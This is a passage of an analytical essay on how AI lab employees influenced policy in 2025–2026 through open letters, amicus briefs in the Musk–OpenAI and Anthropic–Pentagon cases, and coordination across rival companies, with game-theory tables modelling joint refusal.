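The percentages are rough because LinkedIn counts anyone who names a company as their employer. That can include contractors and former employees, and it misses staff without a profile. Anthropic's own count was about 5,300 in September, when it was still hiring quickly. LinkedIn therefore probably overcounted Anthropic's staff in July, and the true share was likely above 10%.

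The Google figure has a larger error in the other direction. The launch-day list gives "Google" as the employer of people across the company, including a security officer in its cloud division, but a headcount of 10,219 is far too low for the whole company. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so if the signers came from all of Google, the share was below 0.2%. DeepMind's own share is unknown because most of the Google signers did not state their division.

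The list was strongest among senior lab leaders. Besides Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, it included four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, also signed. thezvi noted that Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, was the only lab conspicuously absent.

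### Did executive backing help?

Executives' signatures showed lawmakers that at least some of the companies would not oppose the idea outright. They also gave each lab information about its rivals. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement created common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. An OpenAI researcher who privately favoured slowing down could now see that Anthropic's chief executive and Meta's chief scientist were prepared to discuss it.

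The statement also did not oblige OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else to do anything. Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. Encode AI, then called Encode Justice, had co-sponsored SB 1047. The employees were therefore not simply repeating what their managers had written, but OpenAI's part in the wording made it unlikely that the statement would contain a demand the company disliked.

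thezvi defends the bargain. He thinks the organisers said about as much as they could without losing important names, and that a call to "stop" would have lost many of them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the statement was progress but too timid. He complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could refer to today's security breaches or to the end of humanity, depending on the reader. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate.

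The 1,386 people who signed the pacing statement had very different reasons for doing so, and some did not support a slowdown. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new governance tools would not become excessive.

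The companies differed in how far they backed the statement. Anthropic had asked for much the same thing in June and supported the statement by pointing to its own research, so its 533 signers were largely agreeing with their employer. They probably ran little risk by joining Amodei, which makes each signature less informative than one on the 2024 SB 1047 letter. There is little sign that they faced the pressure OpenAI staff felt in 2023, because about nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed by that evening. OpenAI's endorsement was more guarded. Google and Meta staff publicly asked for something their employers had not endorsed, so their signatures are the most similar to those on the SB 1047 letter.

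Signers still had other disagreements with their employers despite executive backing. Launch-day signers Jacob Coxon, Sofia Liguori, Bilal Chughtai, Joshua Engels and Robert O'Callahan left Anthropic or Google in the following months, and OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who was also on the launch-day list.

### What government did next

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the statement on 4 August. He called for mandatory rules, citing the employees' warning and the recent hacking incidents (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). His is one of the few official responses that clearly refer to the statement.

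On 3 September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI asked the labs to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Five weeks earlier, employees had appealed to government because no lab would slow down alone. Competition law may also limit what rival labs can agree to, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) describes how they can reduce that risk.

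The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed its accord on superintelligence in September, and officials met them on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the commitments. Each company has until the end of December to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will keep its models out of systems they should not enter. Minimum internal standards are due by the end of January, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

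These commitments do not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. They respond much more closely to the July break-in than to the employees' request, and the government would have had a reason to seek them even without the statement. If a later law restricted training, auditors could verify that companies complied.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), Senate Democrats were preparing comprehensive AI legislation for the new session, though any bill would still need the president's signature. Voters had many reasons for choosing a new Congress, and Parekh attributes part of the result to anger over data centres.

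### What the companies did next

OpenAI had already paused some model training, which Altman attributed to the Hugging Face breach and not to his employees' statement, and it paused work on its most capable models again in September. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November the company published figures showing how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining and invited rivals to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and OpenAI suggested using its rate of improvement to measure the pace of progress. This is the sort of technical tool the employees had requested, although a company could choose which figures to publish.

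In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation. In Parekh's summary, labs would assess the risks of every frontier model when training or internal use began, before any release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models and could block a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs, as bank examiners work inside banks. A qualified agency would hold back models that became too capable for their safeguards. A waiting period would limit how quickly a lab could use a new model to build the next one.

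Anthropic adopted a short version of that waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work is still allowed. The period could grow over time, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier lab, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

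In 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener to remove penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. Its chief executive, Amodei, now wants an agency with the power to stop a model from being trained. He also wants states to be free to go beyond any federal law, and to strengthen laws like SB 53. The position of Anthropic, one of the five employers, now goes further than that of the staff who signed the SB 1047 letter. The most likely cause is the progress of its own models, which Amodei cites, though years of argument with colleagues may have contributed.

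It is similarly uncertain how much credit the pacing statement deserves. Amodei and Altman were already talking about slowing down before it appeared, and the Hugging Face breach gave every company a reason to look cautious. The statement did spread the word "pacing" and prompted outsiders to work out what it might involve. Lifland and colleagues spent most of the following week drafting proposals for pacing within the United States. In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on the capability of superintelligence. But Parekh points out that they did not propose a waiting period or a government role in enforcing the limits, which is what the employees had asked Washington to help build.

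### The sceptics' case

Some critics doubt the prediction behind the statement, including two whom Scientific American quoted after Anthropic's June announcement. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of joining a "hype train" over recursive self-improvement. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, thought AI would simply keep improving, perhaps faster and perhaps not. The evidence on automated research is mixed, so the employees could be wrong about how close recursive self-improvement is. Their request would still be reasonable, because they asked for preparation, and tools that went unused would do little harm compared with a needless slowdown.

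Others suspect self-interest. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced its delay 11 days later. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot verify when Anthropic had planned to start training, that the company kept releasing products throughout the autumn, and that its October filing had already disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk. Anthropic itself also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway. These points give lawmakers a reason to ask for evidence from people who do not own Anthropic stock, but they do not show that the employees who signed in July were insincere.

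Critics who fear superintelligence object that the steps are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Waiting 14 days after each would add 84 days in all. Even the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress would add only 12 to 18 months, and the real delay would be shorter if researchers kept using the previous model while they waited.

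A reader of thezvi's blog doubted that the employees had chosen the right target. He argued that open letters work when they pressure management, as at OpenAI in 2023, but that the US government does not want to hand control of a military technology to an international body. He added that the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little influence even though they had built them. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that they often don't know which warnings to trust, so a credible public statement helps them justify acting. Gottheimer's response fits the second view, but one congressman cannot change the policy of a government whose president belongs to the other party.

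The most common objection is that China would overtake the United States if American labs slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If US labs had less computing power or could not automate their research, they would lose much of their lead but probably keep some of it, because Chinese labs would also have less to copy. These estimates depend on many uncertain assumptions, and a long slowdown could still erase the lead. They still suggest that Congress could begin with American companies while it waits for the international effort that the employees requested.

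## Court filings by current and former employees

Courts appeal to employees who want a binding decision, because a judge has to decide the case before her, while a governor or a congressman can ignore a letter. But the parties control a lawsuit, and lab employees were not parties in the two cases that drew in the most of them, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and Anthropic's suit against the US government. In both, they asked the judge to consider an amicus brief.

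### What an amicus brief can do

People who file an amicus brief are not parties to the case, so they cannot call witnesses, ask for a remedy or appeal. In a US district court they normally need the judge's permission ("leave") to file. The judge can refuse it, or grant it and give the brief no weight. An amicus brief is most useful to a judge when it explains something the parties have not, such as how a ruling would affect people who are not in court.

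Courts usually get facts from declarations and testimony rather than from briefs. A person can sign a declaration under penalty of perjury, and a party can then file it as evidence. At a trial, witnesses testify under oath and the other side's lawyers can cross-examine them. A former employee who heard an executive make a promise may therefore help a court more as a witness than by writing a brief. But the parties' lawyers choose the witnesses and the questions, so a witness has little chance to argue for what she thinks the company should do.

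### What the former OpenAI employees argued

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and pursue charitable projects. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, was already suing OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for abandoning the nonprofit mission, and wanted the court to stop the plan.

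On 11 April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for leave to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists their names. Most had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy. They included Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had campaigned for SB 1047, and Rosie Campbell, who later testified at the trial. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented them.

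According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, the signers, who had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, began by saying that the company had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people who worried about AI safety. Some recruits had turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit would keep development ethical. Altman had described the structure in similar terms to the US Senate in May 2023, testifying that the nonprofit was in control, that investors' and employees' profits were capped, and that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was humanity.

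The signers argued that the nonprofit's control mattered because of a promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which they called "merge-and-assist". If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Keeping that promise could cost investors a great deal of money, so it is believable only if someone who does not answer to investors can enforce it. Under the December plan, the signers argued, shareholders would have every reason to race ahead and perhaps to neglect safety. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quotes their conclusion that a nonprofit that gave up its controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission".

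The argument about incentives is strong because even well-meaning directors would find it hard to give up a race if shareholders could replace them. It is less clear how much protection the old structure gave, since staff and investors forced the nonprofit's directors to take Altman back in November 2023. The signers could answer that formal control still gives a court or a regulator something to enforce.

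One signer, Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration. He accused Altman of lying to employees about his part in the secrecy agreements OpenAI imposed on departing employees, and he called the charter a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is some reason for caution. But he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also wrote on X that the filing had nothing to do with Musk and that the nonprofit had to keep control.

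OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It also pointed out that Anthropic, where some of the signers worked, was a public benefit corporation too. Neither point answered the signers' main objection, which was that the nonprofit would survive but lose control of the business, and Anthropic had never promised them that a charity would be in charge.

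### Why the judge refused the brief

Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 1 May 2025. In a footnote to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), she wrote that the brief "contains factual assertions and does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues".

The timing explains much of this. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked the judge to dismiss many of Musk's claims before trial. On such a motion, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would add up to a legal claim, so more evidence makes no difference. She also had to consider promises made to Musk, while the signers were mostly describing promises made to themselves.

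Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, filed its brief at a better moment than the former employees did. Musk was then asking for a preliminary injunction, an order to halt the restructuring until the trial. A judge considering such a request has to weigh the public interest, and Encode (2024) argued that stopping the restructuring would serve it. The court accepted the brief, although Encode knew far less about OpenAI than the former employees did.

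Gonzalez Rogers rejected the former employees' brief, but in the same order she allowed Musk to pursue claims that OpenAI had broken an implied contract, committed fraud and breached a charitable trust, which is a duty to use donations as donors intended. She had earlier called it a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made any legally binding promises.

### The appeal to the attorneys general

Musk's lawsuit was also poorly suited to defending the nonprofit. The judge had ruled that he lacked standing to seek remedies on its behalf, as OpenAI (2026) reminded her before the trial. Members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's duties, even though it exists for their benefit. In the United States, that job falls mainly to state attorneys general. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates, both had authority over it.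 Musk had tried to name Bonta's office as an involuntary defendant, but the judge had already disposed of the relevant claim.

Less than two weeks after filing the brief, some of its signers joined a public letter appealing to the two attorneys general. Fortune reports that Lessig, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell also signed. The signers sent the letter to the nonprofit's directors as well.

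Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* relied on OpenAI's articles of incorporation, the legal document that created the charity and defined its purpose. It argued that the founders set up a nonprofit because they thought the public would be harmed if a company seeking profit developed artificial general intelligence, and that this created "a legally enforceable duty to favor the interests of the public over investors". It also quoted Brockman's statement that OpenAI's goal was not to be the one to build the technology but to make sure it went well for the world.

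The letter raised many of the same issues as the brief but went to officials who could act on it. An attorney general can investigate, negotiate conditions and sue to block a charity from giving up control of its assets, and does not need to show that anyone broke a promise to Elon Musk.

### OpenAI changes its plan

On 5 May 2025, four days after the judge refused the brief, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Bret Taylor, the chairman, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Further negotiations followed, and SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) describes those with California as months of "tense back-and-forth". OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, and neither state objected.

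| Feature | Original structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit's board | New company | Nonprofit appoints and can remove the new company's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Everything above the caps | Shares | About 26% of the shares, then worth $130 billion |

The former employees therefore got the main thing they had asked for, at least on paper, but not the limit on profits. Jennings also attached conditions to her approval. On safety and security questions, the new company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee under the nonprofit can stop a model's release. These terms partly address the fear that investors would push the company to neglect safety.

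Whether the safeguards work depends on the directors. When the restructuring took effect, almost all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. Jennings required the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board. Directors who supervise themselves may not be strict, and the safety committee is effective only if its members are willing to use its power against colleagues.

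### How much the brief achieved

The brief had no legal effect on the lawsuit, so any influence it had on OpenAI's change of plan must have come through publicity or the attorneys general.

The attorneys general had the most leverage. According to The Decoder, investors had made some of their funding depend on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025. A state could have cost OpenAI a great deal by suing, even if it lost. Musk's lawsuit was a smaller threat. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused him an injunction, though she offered an early trial that autumn because of "the public interest at stake", according to Courthouse News. By April the trial was set for spring 2026, after the funding deadline.

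Taylor's explanation is therefore plausible, although OpenAI still needed two regulators' approval and so had good reason to credit them. The civic leaders he mentioned might include the people who signed the open letter. Many other groups also objected, including California charities that wanted OpenAI to pay the full value of the nonprofit's assets. Former staff had also criticised the plan publicly, including Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had led its work on controlling highly capable AI.

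The 12 could offer first-hand evidence that OpenAI had used nonprofit control as a selling point, which made it harder for the company to dismiss the structure as a technicality. The attorneys general may have found that evidence useful, but neither has publicly explained how much it mattered. The brief probably deserves a small share of the credit for the reversal, but the former employees' direct appeal to the states was better targeted.

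### What happened at the trial

Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026, with only a handful of his original 26 claims left. Several former OpenAI insiders testified, and Campbell told the jury about safety work she had seen the company scale back. She could present some of the facts that the judge had refused to read from the 12, but only in answer to lawyers' questions.

Testimony can also force an executive to respond. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo confronted Altman with former colleagues' statements, including Mira Murati's claim that he told different people opposite things. According to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, Altman repeatedly said he had not seen their testimony but conceded that he had heard people call him deceptive.

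None of this affected the verdict that Musk had sued too late. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the jury reached it in about 90 minutes. The verdict was advisory, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit). The jury thought Musk had known enough to sue by 2021, and he filed in 2024.

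No court has decided whether OpenAI broke the promises that the former employees described. Musk said he would appeal, and a separate claim that OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law was still open. Musk had asked the court to unwind the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm. Even if he had won, the court might not have restored the old structure. Engadget described the judge as clearly reluctant to undo an arrangement that public officials had negotiated.

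### OpenAI and Google staff support Anthropic

On 9 March 2026, Anthropic sued the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, in San Francisco to overturn the Pentagon's labeling of the company as a "supply chain risk". The same day, a group of current employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, asked the court for permission to file a brief in the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

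*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 30 people, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had joined the brief by the next day. Two weeks later, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) put the number at nearly 50.

The employees argued that the Pentagon had acted "recklessly" and could have cancelled the contract and found another supplier if it disliked Anthropic's terms. They said that punishing the company instead would discourage people across the field from openly discussing the risks of AI, which would weaken American competitiveness. They also defended Anthropic's restrictions, writing that today's best systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting" and should not be used for mass surveillance of Americans.

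The signers' support was credible because they worked for Anthropic's competitors, but it was not clearly against their employers' interests. The supplier replacing Anthropic might well have been OpenAI or Google. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, which named it as an affiliate in a court disclosure. The signers defended Anthropic's right to refuse the work without being punished, but did not claim that it had a right to keep the contract.

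Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She found that the company would probably succeed in showing that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against its speech, and had denied it due process. Both findings are close to the employees' complaint about punishment, but Anthropic had made the same argument itself, supported by sworn declarations from its executives.

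Many other outsiders filed briefs, including Microsoft, free speech groups, a federal employees' union and former senior military officers. PPC Land described the officers' brief as especially influential. Lin quoted their warning that the Pentagon's order would damage military readiness, which helped rebut the government's claim that an injunction would disrupt operations. The employees' technical warning was less useful to her because she did not have to decide whether AI can safely choose targets. Anthropic could have won even if it was wrong about autonomous weapons, since the government may not punish a company for its opinions.

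The employees' statements about open discussion were more relevant. In a retaliation case, courts ask whether the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. Engineers at rival labs were among those the Pentagon's action might silence, so they could address this question directly.

OpenAI and Google employees backed Anthropic again in June, when it asked Lin for a final ruling without a trial. *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reports that they described the risks of lethal weapons operating without human oversight, in support of Anthropic's claim that the government had acted arbitrarily. Their expertise carried more legal weight on this claim because an agency acts arbitrarily if it has no reasonable basis for its decision. If engineers at competing companies shared Anthropic's concerns, the government would find it harder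 to treat those concerns as a sign of bad faith.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on all three grounds, set aside the designation and barred the government from enforcing it. She described the government's evidence as "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Daily Journal quotes her as writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

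The government had designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in an appeals court in Washington. The court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In their view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a company that builds restrictions into its model might stop the model from doing work the military needed.

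On that reasoning, a developer's control over its own model can be a supply chain risk even if everyone agrees that its restrictions are sensible. Evidence that Anthropic's concerns are sincere, or that rival engineers share them, therefore does not help the company's case much. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Those companies could include OpenAI or Google if their staff persuaded them to adopt limits like Anthropic's.

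Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling. Unless the challenge succeeds, defense contractors must still keep the company's models out of the work the designation covers.

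## Agreements among employees of rival companies

In March 2026, OpenAI and Google employees backed Anthropic in court after the Pentagon had cut Anthropic off and signed a deal with OpenAI. Less than two weeks earlier, employees of both companies had tried to prevent this by asking their employers to refuse the Pentagon's terms together.

An engineer who opposed those terms had good reason to want a joint refusal. If Google turned down the work and OpenAI took it, the military would still get a capable model and Google would have lost a customer for nothing. OpenAI's staff could reason the same way about Google. In 1967 the economist Amartya Sen called this kind of situation an assurance problem, because each side would do its part if it were confident the other would too.

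### When it pays to refuse

Suppose the staff of two companies, A and B, can each decide whether their employer accepts a demand that both groups dislike. The table shows the value of each outcome to A's staff, then to B's.

| | B refuses | B complies |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A complies** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability, as A's staff estimate it, that B will refuse. If A refuses, the expected value for its staff is 3*p*. If A complies, it is 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Refusing is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, which means when *p* is above one half.

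The two groups could easily end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 3, because neither trusts the other enough to refuse. They can fix this by talking and promising each other to refuse. Once A's staff expect B's staff to refuse, they have no reason to break their own promise, since complying would give them 2 instead of 3.

If the payoff for complying alone rises from 2 to 4, perhaps because the company that complies wins its rival's business, complying is worth 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. That is always one more than the 3*p* from refusing, however much the groups trust each other. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone won't solve it because each side gains by breaking them.

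A government that wants compliance can also punish a company that refuses alone. If refusing alone is worth −2 instead of the 0 in the original table, A's staff should refuse only if *p* is above three quarters.

Staff and executives may value the same outcomes differently. An engineer who objects to a contract gains little from the revenue, so she may prefer to refuse the work if employees at rival companies also refuse, while her chief executive may want the contract even if rivals turn it down. If so, employees of rival companies could reach an agreement that their managers could not. Equity narrows this difference, because an engineer who owns shares also gains when her company takes a rival's customer.

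### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the only large commercial developer whose models the Pentagon had approved for classified use, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). It wanted its contracts to keep forbidding the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use".

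Dario Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected to domestic surveillance on principle, writing that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that today's models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability.

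Defense officials told Axios that they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or rushing autonomous weapons into use (*Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). They objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI, and worried that Anthropic might raise questions at a critical moment. Anthropic denied that it would, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

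On Tuesday 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday to agree. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to use Claude without the company's consent. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He refused on Thursday.

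The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. OpenAI made its decision between the announcement and the letter, when Hegseth's broader threat was the only public one.

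### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The employees' letter appeared on the Thursday that Amodei refused the Pentagon. It accused the Pentagon of negotiating with Google and OpenAI to get what Anthropic had refused, and of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that its rival would give in. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, the signers argued that this strategy could work only while they did not know where the others stood, which is almost exactly an assurance problem. They asked both companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

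The organisers worked for neither company and said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified that signers were current employees and let them withhold their names, which about half did.

That evening the letter had more than 200 signatures, over 160 from Google and over 40 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that the total passed 450 before news of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* reported 787 signatures by Monday 2 March, 691 from Google and 96 from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported almost a thousand.

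Roughly half the signatures came after OpenAI had agreed to terms, too late to assure Google's managers that OpenAI would refuse. Even on the first evening, the managers could have learned from the letter only that some OpenAI employees wanted their company to refuse, not whether it would. The 96 OpenAI signers were about 1% of the company's staff, and the letter did not commit anyone to resign or refuse work.

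In a memo to staff on Thursday evening, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic and that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry". He added that he still wanted a deal for classified work that respected those limits. So by Friday morning, each company had public evidence that the others opposed the same uses. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but officials did not consider its model Grok a full replacement for Claude.

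### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

Altman told an all-hands meeting on Friday afternoon that an agreement was emerging, and announced it a few hours later. He told staff that the government was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract and would not force the company to make a model do a task the model had refused.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces part of the contract, which lets the military use the models for "all lawful purposes". It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control, which adds little to the existing rules. OpenAI argues that the contract holds the department to those rules as they stood when it was signed, even if they are later loosened. The contract also limits the models to the cloud, which OpenAI says would prevent anyone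 from running them on a weapon, and keeps OpenAI's safety filters in place and its security-cleared staff involved.

Some OpenAI employees were not convinced. Fortune (2026) reports that Leo Gao, who works on aligning AI models with human values, called the safeguards "window dressing". Another researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it. Staff also asked for independent lawyers to read the whole contract and explain it to them.

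By 2 March, OpenAI had obtained new wording that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. This covered the loophole Amodei had described. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the models without a new agreement. The weapons clause did not change. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes protests from customers as well as staff, so the employees can claim part of the credit.

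Two months later, Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon for classified projects, on weaker terms. Its spokesperson still told the Washington Examiner that the company supported a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*).

Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the companies could have "closed ranks" but let the administration play them off against one another. Their behaviour fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the assurance problem the signers described. OpenAI signed its contract knowing that Anthropic had refused, on the day Anthropic lost its government business. But OpenAI's managers could reply that they never abandoned the joint position, because they believed their contract protected the same red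 lines. They also asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and opposed the supply chain label.

That reply exposes a weakness in the letter, which did not specify what counted as refusing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all opposed mass surveillance, but only Anthropic made its opposition a condition of doing business. A stronger pledge would have named a contract term, such as a surveillance ban the company could enforce, so that staff at one lab could check whether the other had kept its word.

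The number of possible suppliers made the problem harder still. Lovely lists seven companies that accepted "any lawful use" in classified work: Google, SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Suppose refusing is worth 3 if all seven refuse and 0 otherwise, while complying is worth 2 if the other six refuse and 1 otherwise. Refusing would then be the better choice for staff at one company only if the chance that all six others refuse was above one half. If the six decide independently and are equally likely to refuse, each must be more than about 89% likely to do so. Groups including Amazon Employees for Climate Justice and No Azure for Apartheid, which campaigns at Microsoft, published another letter that Friday, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. The letter widened the protest, but Nvidia, for one, remained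 largely outside it.

A company that refuses alone may now also face a longer punishment, because the designation that the Washington appeals court upheld in September is still in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. OpenAI's contract gives the company full discretion over its safety filters, so the government could make a similar complaint about OpenAI.

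### Group chats, dinners and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

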